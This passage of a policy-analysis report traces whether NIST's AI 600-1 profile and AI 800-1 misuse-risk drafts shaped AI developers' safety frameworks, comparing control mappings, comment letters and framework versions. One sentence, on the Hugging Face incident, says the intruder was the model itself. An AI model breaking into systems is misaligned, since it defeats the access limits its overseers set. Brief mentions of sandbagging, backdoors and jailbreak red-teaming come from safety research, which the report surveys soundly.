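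The first release had a separate mapping to AI 600-1, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1 combines AI 600-1 with the AI RMF. Readers can't tell from the new totals whether the 18 full matches are with the 2024 profile or the older, more general framework. AI 800-1 isn't among the five texts, perhaps because CSA saw little point in mapping to a draft.

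CSA also offers ways to check a company's controls, which a mapping table alone does not. A company can submit a self-assessment against the matrix to CSA's public registry or pay for a third-party audit. An audit is evidence that a control exists and works. But the auditor examines CSA's control, which the company may have had for years before CSA mapped it to NIST guidance.

Two other industry sources could contain similar mappings. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a benchmark that scores how safely AI systems respond to hazardous prompts. IBM publishes the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks. It is still unclear whether either one maps its categories to AI 600-1, and whether its categories came before or after NIST's. A first step would be to check archived versions from before July 2024, since any category already in them can't have come from the final profile.

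### What the Frontier Model Forum cites

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Since April 2025 it has published technical reports on how to carry out safety frameworks. When it introduced the series, it referred to the commitments that companies made at Seoul but not to any NIST guidance.

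The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report covers which risks belong in a safety framework and how developers set thresholds. Its web version names no NIST document, even though the Forum had sent NIST comments on the first draft of AI 800-1 in September 2024, according to the Forum's website. The report does cite other government sources. It refers to the UK's National Risk Register and a definition from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, to explain what counts as a catastrophe.

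The report covers two subjects central to AI 800-1. One is threat modelling, which the Forum says is adapted from methods used in cybersecurity and national security. NIST could have drawn its threat profiles from the same fields, so a developer's threat models may resemble the draft without being based on it.

The other subject is marginal risk, for which the Forum relies on its members' own policies. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools and information already available, including models that anyone can download. Anthropic's first assessment of a model uses a fixed baseline from 2023.

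The Forum also gives an argument against relying on marginal risk alone. If each new model adds only a little risk beyond existing models, each can pass the test while total risk grows, which the Forum calls "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids this problem but may put a careful developer at a disadvantage when rivals release similar models with weaker safeguards. The Forum does not settle which approach is better. A developer that had taken its baseline from the second draft of AI 800-1, published five months earlier, would have had an obvious reason to cite the draft in this discussion.

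Other reports in the Frontier Model Forum's series have yet to be checked for NIST citations, including those on capability assessments, advanced cyber risks, safeguards and third-party assessments. The capability assessments report describes an uplift study in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, but such studies predate AI 800-1, so the example doesn't show that the report drew on NIST. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is based on discussions among experts at member firms.

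The Frontier Model Forum may also influence NIST. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) offered its members' expertise and shared conclusions for a planned standard on AI testing. If a later NIST text resembles the Forum's reports, its member companies may be the source.

### The Berkeley profile

Outside industry, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley added actions and resources from AI 600-1 to their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), according to its list of changes for version 1.1, from January 2025. The profile, first published in 2023, gives guidance to developers of the largest models, arranged by the AI RMF's functions and subcategories.

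This does well on the four tests for attributing a change to NIST. The text names the exact document, the dates are in the right order, and its own statement leaves little need to look for another cause. The actions taken from the profile also couldn't have appeared in a 2023 text, because NIST published the profile in July 2024. None of the developer frameworks and cards described above contains as clear a claim about AI 600-1.

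It is less clear which actions they took. The list of changes has a single entry for AI 600-1 and doesn't itemize it. The authors list these other changes separately:

- They added resources on red-teaming and benchmark tests, transparency, documentation, tracking of policy, audits of training data and protection of model weights.
- They expanded the discussion of manipulation and deception, disruption of jobs, and hidden backdoors that may be impossible to remove.
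- They also wrote more on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true ability on a test, and on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

Some of these may overlap with what the Berkeley profile took from NIST, but the last pair probably doesn't, because AI 600-1 leaves out speculative risks of that kind. A proper list would require comparing the profile's two versions subcategory by subcategory and checking each new action against the NIST text.

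The change is also to guidance, which developers are free to ignore. Barrett and colleagues expect anyone who uses the profile to take at least its high-priority steps, which include setting limits on acceptable risk and revisiting the assessments before each major decision to develop or release a model. They don't claim in their introduction that AI 600-1 caused any company to take these steps. A companion document reports a "retrospective test use" of the guidance on foundation models. Judging by its title, it covers a test of the profile rather than companies' adoption of it.

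Barrett and colleagues say they based the Berkeley profile's guidance partly on what DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face were already doing. For example, they cite OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, which listed several kinds of potential misuse. If OpenAI's current practice matches a passage of the Berkeley profile, that passage may have come from OpenAI. Barrett and colleagues also wanted their work to inform NIST's Generative AI Profile, so the two teams may have influenced each other.

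The Berkeley profile could still pass NIST's ideas on to a developer. Suppose an engineer at Larch adopts an action from version 1.1 and credits Berkeley. If the Berkeley team took that action from AI 600-1, NIST would have changed Larch's practice without appearing in any of Larch's documents, and a search only for "NIST" would miss it. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the same centre published a separate profile for AI agents in February 2026. That profile would be worth checking for the same reason.

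### Arguments for and against mappings

When the Cloud Security Alliance opened its draft mapping for comment, it said it wanted to promote consistent and secure deployment, make compliance easier, and help governance programmes work together. The strongest practical argument for such mappings is that they save people from working out the overlap again for every new framework. For example, CPL-01 appears in SCF's tables for both ISO/IEC 42001 and AI 600-1, so a company can keep one set of records on its legal duties and show it to auditors or customers who ask about either text.

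A more modest benefit of these tables is a shared vocabulary. If a bank asks about GV-1.3-003 and its supplier keeps records under AAT-10, the two can establish that they mean the same kind of testing, though the bank still has to ask what the supplier tested for.

The main argument against mappings is that almost any practice fits a broad enough category. SCF, for example, uses AAT-01 for 14 different actions. The table itself is defensible because SCF publishes the type and strength of each match, which lets readers tell partial overlap from full coverage. Readers can't do that when a company summarizes the table as "our controls are mapped to NIST AI 600-1" and leaves out the scores.

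A mapping also saves a company money by letting it reuse controls it already has. The more closely those existing controls match NIST's guidance, the less the mapping shows about whether anyone changed anything. A table full of strong matches therefore provides almost no evidence of NIST's influence.

Gaps are the exception, since a company that finds one has a reason to act. None of the mappings to AI 600-1 described here includes a documented case of someone finding a gap and then closing it. SCF left its three empty rows open, and CSA's published totals count gaps in NIST's texts rather than its own. The best examples may be in companies' internal tables, which outsiders rarely see. A company has little to gain from publishing a list of safeguards it lacked, even if it has since added them.

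## What comment letters asked for and what NIST changed

NIST's consultations on AI 800-1 left a dated record of which texts came first, which mapping tables rarely show. Organizations sent written comments in September 2024, between the July 2024 and January 2025 drafts. If a commenter asked for something that is missing from the first draft but appears in the second, NIST may have taken the idea from the commenter.

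A comment letter is good evidence of what an organization wanted NIST to write, but not of what the organization did afterwards, because a company can praise a recommendation and never follow it. It is also hard to tell whether a particular letter led to a revision, since several commenters may have made the same request and some could also reach NIST's staff through its AI consortium.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its members

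The most useful letter would be one in which a frontier developer said it already followed a recommendation, couldn't follow it, or would change something because of it. One search for letters from Anthropic and OpenAI found none. It is still unclear whether either company, or Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, sent its own letter. In both drafts, NIST told commenters that the Freedom of Information Act applied to their comments, so anyone could request them.

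The Frontier Model Forum (2024), which represents several of these developers, submitted comments on 9 September 2024. It said they reflected areas of consensus and drew on its member firms' expertise. It didn't say any member would change a test or safeguard because of the draft, and it didn't call any recommendation unworkable.

The Frontier Model Forum came closest to describing existing practice in its comments on threat profiles. NIST had suggested consulting outside experts, and the Forum replied that its own meetings with specialists had shown this to be essential. It asked NIST to specify who counts as an expert, and suggested microbiologists, virologists and others with laboratory experience for biological threats. These comments don't show how any individual member builds its threat profiles.

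The Forum's main reservation was about disclosure. In the first draft, NIST recommended documenting each evaluation in enough detail to reproduce it. The Forum warned that publishing such details could help attackers, and that published test questions could end up in training data and spoil the test. It suggested that developers release some prompts and withhold the rest. The first draft already partly allowed for this, since it asked for only a representative subset of the test data. In the second draft, NIST kept the recommendation on documentation but added that organizations might share sensitive details only with national security authorities.

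The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish between a model and a system, which is the model together with the safeguards and software around it. In the second draft, NIST still didn't define the difference in the glossary, but it suggested testing a model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. CAISI's later evaluations resemble this recommendation and others, so a practice that looks like NIST's own may have come partly from the companies NIST was advising.

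### Developers' documents in NIST's endnotes

NIST drew on developers' work before any of these letters arrived. In the first draft, it suggested that developers document their key threat profiles, and in an endnote to that suggestion it cited four safety frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Magic's AGI Readiness Policy.

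In other endnotes, NIST similarly cited safety policies from Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Inflection and OpenAI for its suggestion to document how a company monitors for misuse. It cited Anthropic's model card addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4 system card for its recommendation to publish evaluation methods and results.

NIST named these documents itself, so the citations are stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between two texts. OpenAI's later cards may therefore match NIST's advice on publishing evaluation results because NIST used an earlier card as its example. Anyone who reads only the second draft will miss part of this history, because it no longer cites the four frameworks beside the threat profiles.

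### Three requests compared with the two drafts

Three other letters on the first draft contain requests specific enough to check:

- Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), mostly researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, wanted NIST to recommend capability thresholds.
- SIIA (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, which has nearly 400 member companies, wanted NIST to label some practices "aspirational".
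- The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, wanted guidance that suited open models.

| Request | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues: use capability thresholds | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to safeguards, with no thresholds |
| SIIA: call a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance exists for it | Each objective is "an aspirational outcome" | Each objective is "a target outcome", and a footnote says that some may be hard to achieve fully |
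| AI Alliance: require confidentiality only where a model needs it | Objective 3 is to manage "the risks of model theft" | Objective 3 is to prevent unauthorized access "if necessary" |

### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

Schuett and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a maximum yearly chance of an attack that kills a given number of people. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a model may reach only if adequate safeguards are in place. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon unless certain filters are working.

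In the first draft, NIST advised developers to deploy a model only if its estimated risk was within their risk tolerance. Schuett and colleagues objected that such estimates are still too unreliable to base release decisions on. They preferred to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, because evaluators can test a model's capabilities more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause.

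Schuett and colleagues also told NIST that several developers already worked this way, citing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They said most developers seemed to start with threat models and then use human uplift studies and risk thresholds to define tiers of capability. They advised NIST to recommend a similar approach.

NIST adopted about half of what the letter proposed. In the second draft, it changed Practice 2.1 from identifying an unacceptable level of misuse risk to matching the capabilities a developer expects with the safeguards those capabilities call for. This connects capabilities to safeguards, as the letter asked, but NIST dropped the risk thresholds without replacing them with capability thresholds. A developer can now follow Practice 2.1 without committing in advance to any level at which a safeguard becomes necessary. A capability threshold in a company's current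 policy is therefore closer to the letter and the companies' older policies than to NIST's latest text.

The letter had less effect on safety frameworks. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers of the most capable models, such as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to adopt a safety framework as described in the Seoul commitments. They also wanted these developers to prepare a safety case before release, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its objectives, NIST mentions the Seoul commitments only to say that developers could align their transparency reports with them. It recommends setting out evidence that the planned safeguards are adequate, which is part of a safety case, but doesn't recommend a full safety case.

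Some smaller requests were more successful. The letter suggested adding physical security to the advice on protecting models, and the second draft includes it in the plan for managing misuse. Schuett and colleagues had credited the idea to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, so the letter may only have passed it on.

They also asked NIST to recommend that developers validate their evaluations and risk estimates, partly by monitoring models after release. This may explain one of the most recognizable items in the January 2025 draft, the comparison of past risk predictions with the real impact of similar models. In the first draft, NIST suggested only that developers keep their early estimates of a model's capabilities together with later measurements. A developer that was already comparing predictions with real impact in 2024 therefore can't have taken the practice from either draft.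 A developer that started later could have got the idea from NIST or from the people who had been recommending it to NIST.

NIST also reordered some practices. Practice 1.3 covers estimating a model's capabilities in the first draft and assessing risk in the second. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, cited "AI 800-1, Practice 1.3" without specifying the draft, readers couldn't tell which practice it claimed to follow.

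### Practices without an established method

In its first draft, NIST listed several reasons why misuse risk is hard to measure, including the lack of good techniques for testing safeguards under real conditions. SIIA started from this list and argued that NIST should take these limits into account in each practice. It asked NIST to provide technical guidance for every practice or, where none existed, to label the practice "aspirational" and give some indication of when guidance would follow.

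SIIA pointed out that policymakers had begun to write NIST guidance into legislation, as Colorado had done in its AI act. It worried that a voluntary practice nobody yet knows how to carry out could become a legal duty. This concern makes the letter somewhat less reliable as evidence about engineering, since a trade association has reason to emphasize difficulty when its members may face penalties.

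NIST had already used the word "aspirational", but for the objectives rather than the practices. In the second draft, it changed "aspirational outcome" to "target outcome", which if anything sounds firmer. It also said in a new footnote that the state of the science may make some objectives hard to achieve fully, and that the practices may then serve mainly to make progress towards them. NIST accepted SIIA's general point but didn't say which practices it applied to, so developers still have to work out which recommendations have a tested method behind them.

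Of these industry letters, SIIA's comes closest to calling a recommendation unworkable. Under Objective 5 of the first draft, NIST advised developers to widen access to a model only once they had adequately managed its misuse risks. SIIA said this would be "extremely difficult for any developer to realize" and perhaps impossible for the developer of an open model. It thought people would expect "managing" a risk to mean reducing it to zero.

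NIST softened the wording of Objective 5 in the second draft. It now advises developers to base their decisions on the available safeguards and how well they work. If a developer can't manage the risk adequately, NIST suggests considering whether to modify or delay the release. The first draft also listed cancelling it. SIIA may have prompted these changes, though it hadn't asked NIST to remove the reference to cancelling.

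NIST kept some firm advice, including its recommendation that developers who rely on keeping a model confidential adjust or halt development if the risk of unauthorized access becomes too high.

### The AI Alliance's claim

In an article introducing its letter, the AI Alliance says that "NIST adopted many of our recommendations". The two drafts partly support this.

The AI Alliance objected to NIST's focus on the companies that first develop a model. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't supervise everyone who downloads them, and the same technical task carries different risks in different uses. The Alliance compared summarizing a restaurant's lunch menu with summarizing threats from a terrorist organization. It asked NIST either to cover everyone involved or to reduce what it expected of the first developer. NIST added a section on the AI supply chain that covers more people.

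Two smaller changes also fit the letter. The words "if necessary" in Objective 3 address the Alliance's concern that advice on model theft might imply that models should be closed. The Alliance had also proposed that developers of open models collect feedback on harmful outputs. In the second draft, NIST added a feedback mechanism to its list of suggested safeguards so that these developers can learn of misuse.

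Other recommendations can't count as adopted because they were already in the first draft. The Alliance asked NIST to recommend red-teaming before release and rewards for people who report flaws. NIST had recommended both in July 2024, in Practices 4.2 and 6.5. It had also advised developers to tell companies that build on a model how to manage misuse risk, which is close to the user guides the Alliance wanted.

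NIST didn't follow the AI Alliance's letter on some larger points. The Alliance wanted NIST to call for research where no established safety method exists, instead of recommending practices that developers couldn't yet carry out. NIST acknowledged the problem but still recommended practices for all seven objectives. The Alliance also wanted more discussion of AI's benefits, but NIST added none to its introduction or scope. In its list of safeguards, NIST still suggests offering a model through a controlled service before releasing the weights, and warns that a developer can do little to take them back afterwards.

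"Some" would therefore be more accurate than "many", and even where NIST made a requested change, it is hard to prove that it "adopted" the request. SIIA had also asked NIST to cover the whole supply chain. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) likewise called for guidance suited to both open and closed models.

Marginal risk is the clearest example of a change with several possible sources. The Frontier Model Forum, SIIA and the AI Alliance all raised it. In the first draft, NIST had already recommended comparing a model with the other tools available to an attacker, but hadn't called this marginal risk. In the second, NIST used the term and focused the whole document on it. The endnote there cites a report on open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department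 agency, and an academic paper that NIST had already cited in July 2024, but no comment letters. NIST didn't need the letters to get the idea, but they may have persuaded it to give the idea more weight.

The Center for Data Innovation also asked for a way to report misuse after deployment. The first draft already advised developers to report incidents to public databases, and NIST later widened its advice on internal reporting to cover concerns from the public. The Center wanted NIST to address multi-agent systems, in which misuse can spread from one agent to another, and Schuett and colleagues asked for advice on monitoring agents. NIST's objective on monitoring still doesn't mention agents.

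SIIA and the AI Alliance both cite AI 600-1, but only to argue about AI 800-1. SIIA compares the new draft unfavourably with the profile, which covers the whole AI life cycle, and the AI Alliance lists the profile among the texts NIST should build on. Neither says that a member company uses the profile. The citations show that both groups knew of it within weeks of its publication.

### Letters on the second draft

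Several groups commented again in March 2025. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) called the second draft "a marked improvement" on the first. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the guidance for the rest of the supply chain and several changes "aligned with our earlier feedback". This is a more careful claim than the AI Alliance's, because a change can align with feedback without resulting from it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025) also sent comments.

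It is not yet clear what these three groups, or the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, still found missing. The first-round requests that NIST did not address suggest some of what a developer would struggle with.

The first difficulty is knowing whether the guidance applies. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models large enough to meet NIST's size criterion, or about 120 excluding narrow models such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought that few if any of these models posed serious risks, but that companies unsure of the definition might be overly cautious. They asked NIST for examples of models that do and do not meet the definition. NIST did not change it.

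Developers covered by the definition then have to decide what to do first. Schuett and colleagues asked NIST to rank the practices by urgency. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* suggested reorganizing the objectives to follow a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST added a diagram that places the objectives around the AI life cycle, but kept their order and didn't rank the practices. The diagram can help developers schedule the work, but not choose between two practices when they can do only one.

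Estimating risk also remains difficult. GovAI's researchers asked in their letter who should make the estimates, whether to express them in numbers, and how to combine them. In the second draft, NIST advises considering both quantitative and qualitative assessments, which partly answers the second question. Two developers could follow that advice and reach very different estimates for the same model.

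The biological appendix is easier to act on. The AI Alliance had complained that NIST expected developers to measure threat profiles but didn't explain how to develop or prioritize them. NIST now gives three examples of non-state attackers: an organized violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It also suggests comparing them by scientific experience, time, access to materials and ability to use AI models. A developer could build a test around one of these attackers, and a reader could recognize the description in a system card.

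## Developer practice before and after the NIST documents

The comment letters record what people asked of NIST. Readers can check whether developers changed their practices by comparing successive versions of the developers' own documents with the dates of the NIST texts. AI 600-1 and the first draft of AI 800-1 came out in July 2024, so NIST can't have originated a practice that a developer had before then, although NIST could still have changed how the developer carried it out.

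Five practices are common enough to compare before and after the NIST documents: written misuse scenarios, capability thresholds, red-teaming of safeguards before release, protection of model weights, and public reporting.

### Three version histories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before NIST released either document, and each tied safeguards to what a model could do. Anthropic defined "AI Safety Levels", each with its own requirements for security and release. OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in several risk areas and allowed release only if the rating was medium or lower after safeguards. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection.

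| Developer | First version | First revision after July 2024 | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | October 2024 | Revised in May 2025; version 3.4 in effect from 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (beta), December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | OpenAI used the framework to classify GPT-6.2 in November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |

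Each company revised its framework within nine months of the first NIST draft, so NIST could have influenced the revisions, but the dates can be misleading. Google DeepMind published its revision less than a month after the second draft of AI 800-1, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the same month. At Seoul in May 2024, these companies had promised to publish frameworks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. That deadline explains the timing much better than the second NIST draft, which was only weeks old and still open for comment.

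For each of the five practices, an early developer document predates the NIST text, and the main later change has a likelier cause than NIST:

| Practice | Early developer document | Passage in AI 800-1 | Later change | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse scenarios | OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, 2019 | Practice 1.1 in the first draft, 1.2 in the second | Developers add harmful manipulation | EU Code of Practice |
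| Capability thresholds | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | None; risk thresholds in the first draft only | OpenAI adopts a 2021 baseline for biological risk | OpenAI's earlier comparisons with existing tools |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, March 2023 | Practice 4.2 | Longer searches for jailbreaks | Models nearing the companies' own thresholds |
| Protection of weights | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Objective 3 | Security goals on RAND's scale | RAND's 2024 report |
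| Public reporting | OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, March 2023 | Practice 7.1 | A risk report with each frontier model | SB 53 and the EU Code |

AI 600-1 adds little to the comparison. Its most relevant action, GV-1.3-003, concerns tests for weapons and cyber misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to such tests in 2023.

### Misuse scenarios: a comparison in full

Who borrowed from whom is easiest to trace for misuse scenarios, because NIST named some of its sources for them. In the first draft, NIST asked developers to specify in each threat profile the capabilities of concern, the actor who might use them, and the malicious tasks that actor might accomplish. An endnote cites four developers' frameworks, which shows that NIST knew of them and thought them relevant, but not which sentences in the draft came from which company.

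In the biological appendix of the second draft, NIST describes uplift studies that cover "the entire ideation-to-release spectrum" without any laboratory work, and cites studies by OpenAI and RAND as examples. OpenAI's study, which it had published in January 2024, divided the making of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and compared people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet. NIST's phrase combines the names of the first and last stages.

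NIST cites the same study again where it suggests mapping capabilities "along key risk pathways of threat profiles" instead of treating each as a separate task. The dates, wording and citations all indicate that OpenAI's test very likely shaped NIST's advice.

In its January 2025 draft, NIST suggests that developers forecast how a model's performance may improve "as available tools and agent scaffolds improve". A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and act in several steps. In an endnote, NIST cites Anthropic's October 2024 policy update for this suggestion. A reader who compared only the January 2025 draft with Anthropic's May 2025 policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had followed NIST on this point. NIST had already warned in July 2024 that attackers may learn to augment a model after release, and had cited METR's work on measuring such improvements.

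NIST also cites developers' documents elsewhere in the second draft's endnotes. It cites OpenAI's o1 system card as evidence that leading models often match human experts on simpler biological tasks. The endnotes to the cyber appendix include Google's Project Naptime, on testing models' offensive security skills, and an OpenAI report on influence and cyber operations. It is not yet established which developers' documents NIST cites in AI 600-1.

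If developers borrowed from NIST, the borrowing would leave the same kinds of trace. The glossary in NIST's January 2025 draft gives a threat profile four parts: the malicious task, the actor, how the actor could use the model, and the mechanism of harm. If a developer wrote only of "threat models" until 2024 and then published "threat profiles" with these four parts, it almost certainly took them from the draft, even without a citation.

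A test based on one of the three attackers in NIST's biological appendix would be nearly as easy to recognize. Neither trace has turned up in the developers' documents described above, but this finding is limited because several of those documents are cards or frameworks that have been only partly checked.

The list of risks did change after July 2024. Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Anthropic's compliance framework covered the same risk by July 2026. The EU Code uses the same term. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) was written for a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on that Code. It lists four key risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

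By contrast, NIST's January 2025 draft of AI 800-1 dropped aid to "deception and obfuscation" from the examples of model misuse in its introduction. The July 2024 draft had included it.

### Capability thresholds

All three companies set capability thresholds before NIST wrote about misuse, and NIST never recommended such thresholds. Risk thresholds appeared only in NIST's first draft, which cited an academic paper for them, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* by Koessler and colleagues, and no developer. Capability thresholds in current frameworks therefore continue a practice from 2023 and show no sign of influence from AI 800-1.

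The 2021 baseline for biological risk in OpenAI's April 2025 revision is the best candidate for a change prompted by NIST. It came three months after NIST's second draft, which emphasized the similar idea of marginal risk.

The change still fails two of the tests for attribution. First, the practice already existed. OpenAI's 2023 framework compared models with existing resources at its lowest level of biological risk, and its January 2024 study measured the difference directly. Second, the baseline isn't specific to NIST. NIST's Practice 1.3 recommends a baseline that includes existing models, so it rises each time someone releases a better one, while OpenAI's stays fixed at 2021. That fixed date was the only new detail, and it departs from what NIST recommends.

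### Red-teaming of safeguards

OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 system card of March 2023 that outside experts had red-teamed the model before release. Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published six months later, the company could release a model at its third safety level only if expert red-teamers had tried and failed to get help that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse.

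Practice 4.2 of AI 800-1 contains nearly the same rule. NIST wrote in July 2024 that a developer should justify a claim that an attacker is unlikely to succeed by verifying that "an adequately resourced red team is unable to misuse the model". NIST may have taken this from Anthropic, but it cited no developer there, and the two could easily have arrived at the rule separately, since people have long tested locks and computer networks in the same way.

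Developers' tests of their safeguards appear to have become much more extensive since the NIST documents came out. In its sample framework, METR would have a developer show that "thousands of hours of red-teaming" find no universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses a model's safeguards. For this it cites research on Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which screen a model's inputs and outputs. NIST suggests neither a number of hours nor a search for universal jailbreaks.

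The developers' own thresholds explain the heavier testing well. According to METR, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each decided by August 2025, as a precaution, that their model might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk. They put matching safeguards in place, as their policies already required, so they did not need new guidance to do it.

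A change made because of NIST would probably follow advice that is unusual enough to search for. In Practice 4.2, NIST advises comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a real attacker, and explaining any gaps when interpreting the result. The first draft also suggests indemnifying red-teamers, which means covering their legal liability for what they do to the model. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, had started publishing in 2025 a table comparing its red team with three kinds of attacker, AI 800-1 would be an obvious possible source.

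### Protection of model weights

Anthropic's first policy also required the company to protect the weights of models with more dangerous capabilities against stronger thieves. In Objective 3 of the first draft, NIST similarly advised developers to increase security in proportion to the misuse risk. It cited RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* to help them assess potential thieves.

RAND's report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which developers have since used. Google DeepMind used them in its February 2025 framework. In its sample, METR requires SL3 before a company develops a model that reaches the tiers for cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons, or automated AI research, with the stated goal of preventing "theft of model weights by most malicious attackers".

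NIST cites the RAND report but does not use its scale in NIST's own practices. A company that writes "SL3" has therefore drawn on RAND, or on someone who did, and any similarity between its framework and AI 800-1 may come from this shared source. More generally, two texts can agree closely even if neither influenced the other.

In its one distinctive step, NIST's first draft advised companies to combine a model's estimated capabilities with "an estimate of the probability of model theft" before developing it. Suppose Larch puts the chance of theft at 2% a year, and the chance that a thief would then use the model in a serious attack at 10%. The combined risk is 0.2% a year, which Larch can compare with the limit it has set.

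In January 2025, NIST still asked developers to estimate the risk from unauthorized access but no longer spelled out this step. If a developer had published such a sum in late 2024, NIST's first draft would have been a strong candidate for the source. None of the documents described above contains one.

The security requirement in METR's sample applies only if at least one open-weight model on the market is no more capable than the developer's own. AI 800-1 contains no such exemption, so a company that adopts one most likely drew on the EU Code or METR.

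### Public reporting

NIST cited cards from OpenAI and Anthropic for its advice on public reporting, too. It also advised developers to update their transparency reports with each major version of a model, citing the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. Those commitments included public reporting of what their models can and can't do.

The main change afterwards came through law. SB 53 requires the companies it covers to publish transparency reports, and the EU Code, as reflected in METR's sample, calls for a report on each model's risks and public summaries where necessary. A developer whose cards became longer and more regular in 2026 had to satisfy both California and the EU, which had more power over it than NIST did.

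The first draft of AI 800-1 included advice on disclosure that would have changed developers' habits. NIST advised companies to share details of their risk management with people independent of development who could hold the company to account, for example by "disclosing risk management deficiencies publicly". This goes well beyond publishing a card, because these people could reveal what the company had left out. In the second draft, NIST still advised sharing but dropped the passage on independent recipients. One way to look for the passage's influence is to check whether any developer set up such an arrangement between the two drafts.

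### Other causes of change after July 2024

The Seoul commitments are the strongest rival to AI 800-1 as an influence on developer practice because they came two months before its first draft and covered much the same ground. The companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay within them, and to publish a framework. They also promised to red-team their models, protect unreleased weights, and report their models' capabilities publicly. These commitments cover at least four of the five practices and, unlike AI 800-1, had a deadline and the companies' signatures.

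The final version of the EU Code came out in July 2025, a year after the first NIST draft. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its influence is easy to trace because people credit it. METR names the Code as its main source, followed by its own *Common Elements*. The current xAI and OpenAI frameworks also refer to the Code, and xAI's does so for its risk terms.

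The sections of METR's sample on identifying risks and setting tiers contain about twenty footnotes, which cite RAND, system cards from three developers, and research on safeguards and sabotage, but no NIST text. METR had good reason to know NIST's two misuse-risk drafts, since both cite its guidance. It may have thought the drafts added nothing to the Code, or it may simply have wanted to help companies comply with European law, for which an American draft is of limited use.

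Companies have also changed their methods after their own accidents. OpenAI, for example, tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, in which the intruder was the model itself. This change could be mistaken for an application of Objective 3 of AI 800-1, on unauthorized access, but that objective is about outsiders and insiders who gain access to a model.

For most changes, then, a deadline, a law or an accident gave the company a stronger reason to act than AI 800-1 did. NIST could still have contributed. For example, an engineer told to meet a Seoul commitment by February 2025 could have used the first NIST draft to work out how. But the company would have made a similar change anyway, and NIST would have influenced only details that nobody has yet identified.

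### What the frameworks still lacked in October 2025

Where NIST asked for more than developers were doing, checking whether they closed the gap is a better test of its influence than looking for practices they already had. The Oxford memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards* makes such a check possible, although it compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards such as ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard, and not with AI 800-1.

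Three elements stand out among those that the frameworks often left implicit:

- What the company means by "risk".
- Why it set a threshold at one level and not another.
- What a test result implies about how likely a harm is and how severe it would be.

A company might trigger extra safeguards when a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. This rule is clear and easy to apply, but it doesn't show how much more likely an attack becomes at 60%, how many people an attack might harm, or why a 50% threshold would have been too cautious. Under a formal standard, the company would have to relate the model's score to the likelihood and severity of an attack, and justify the threshold.

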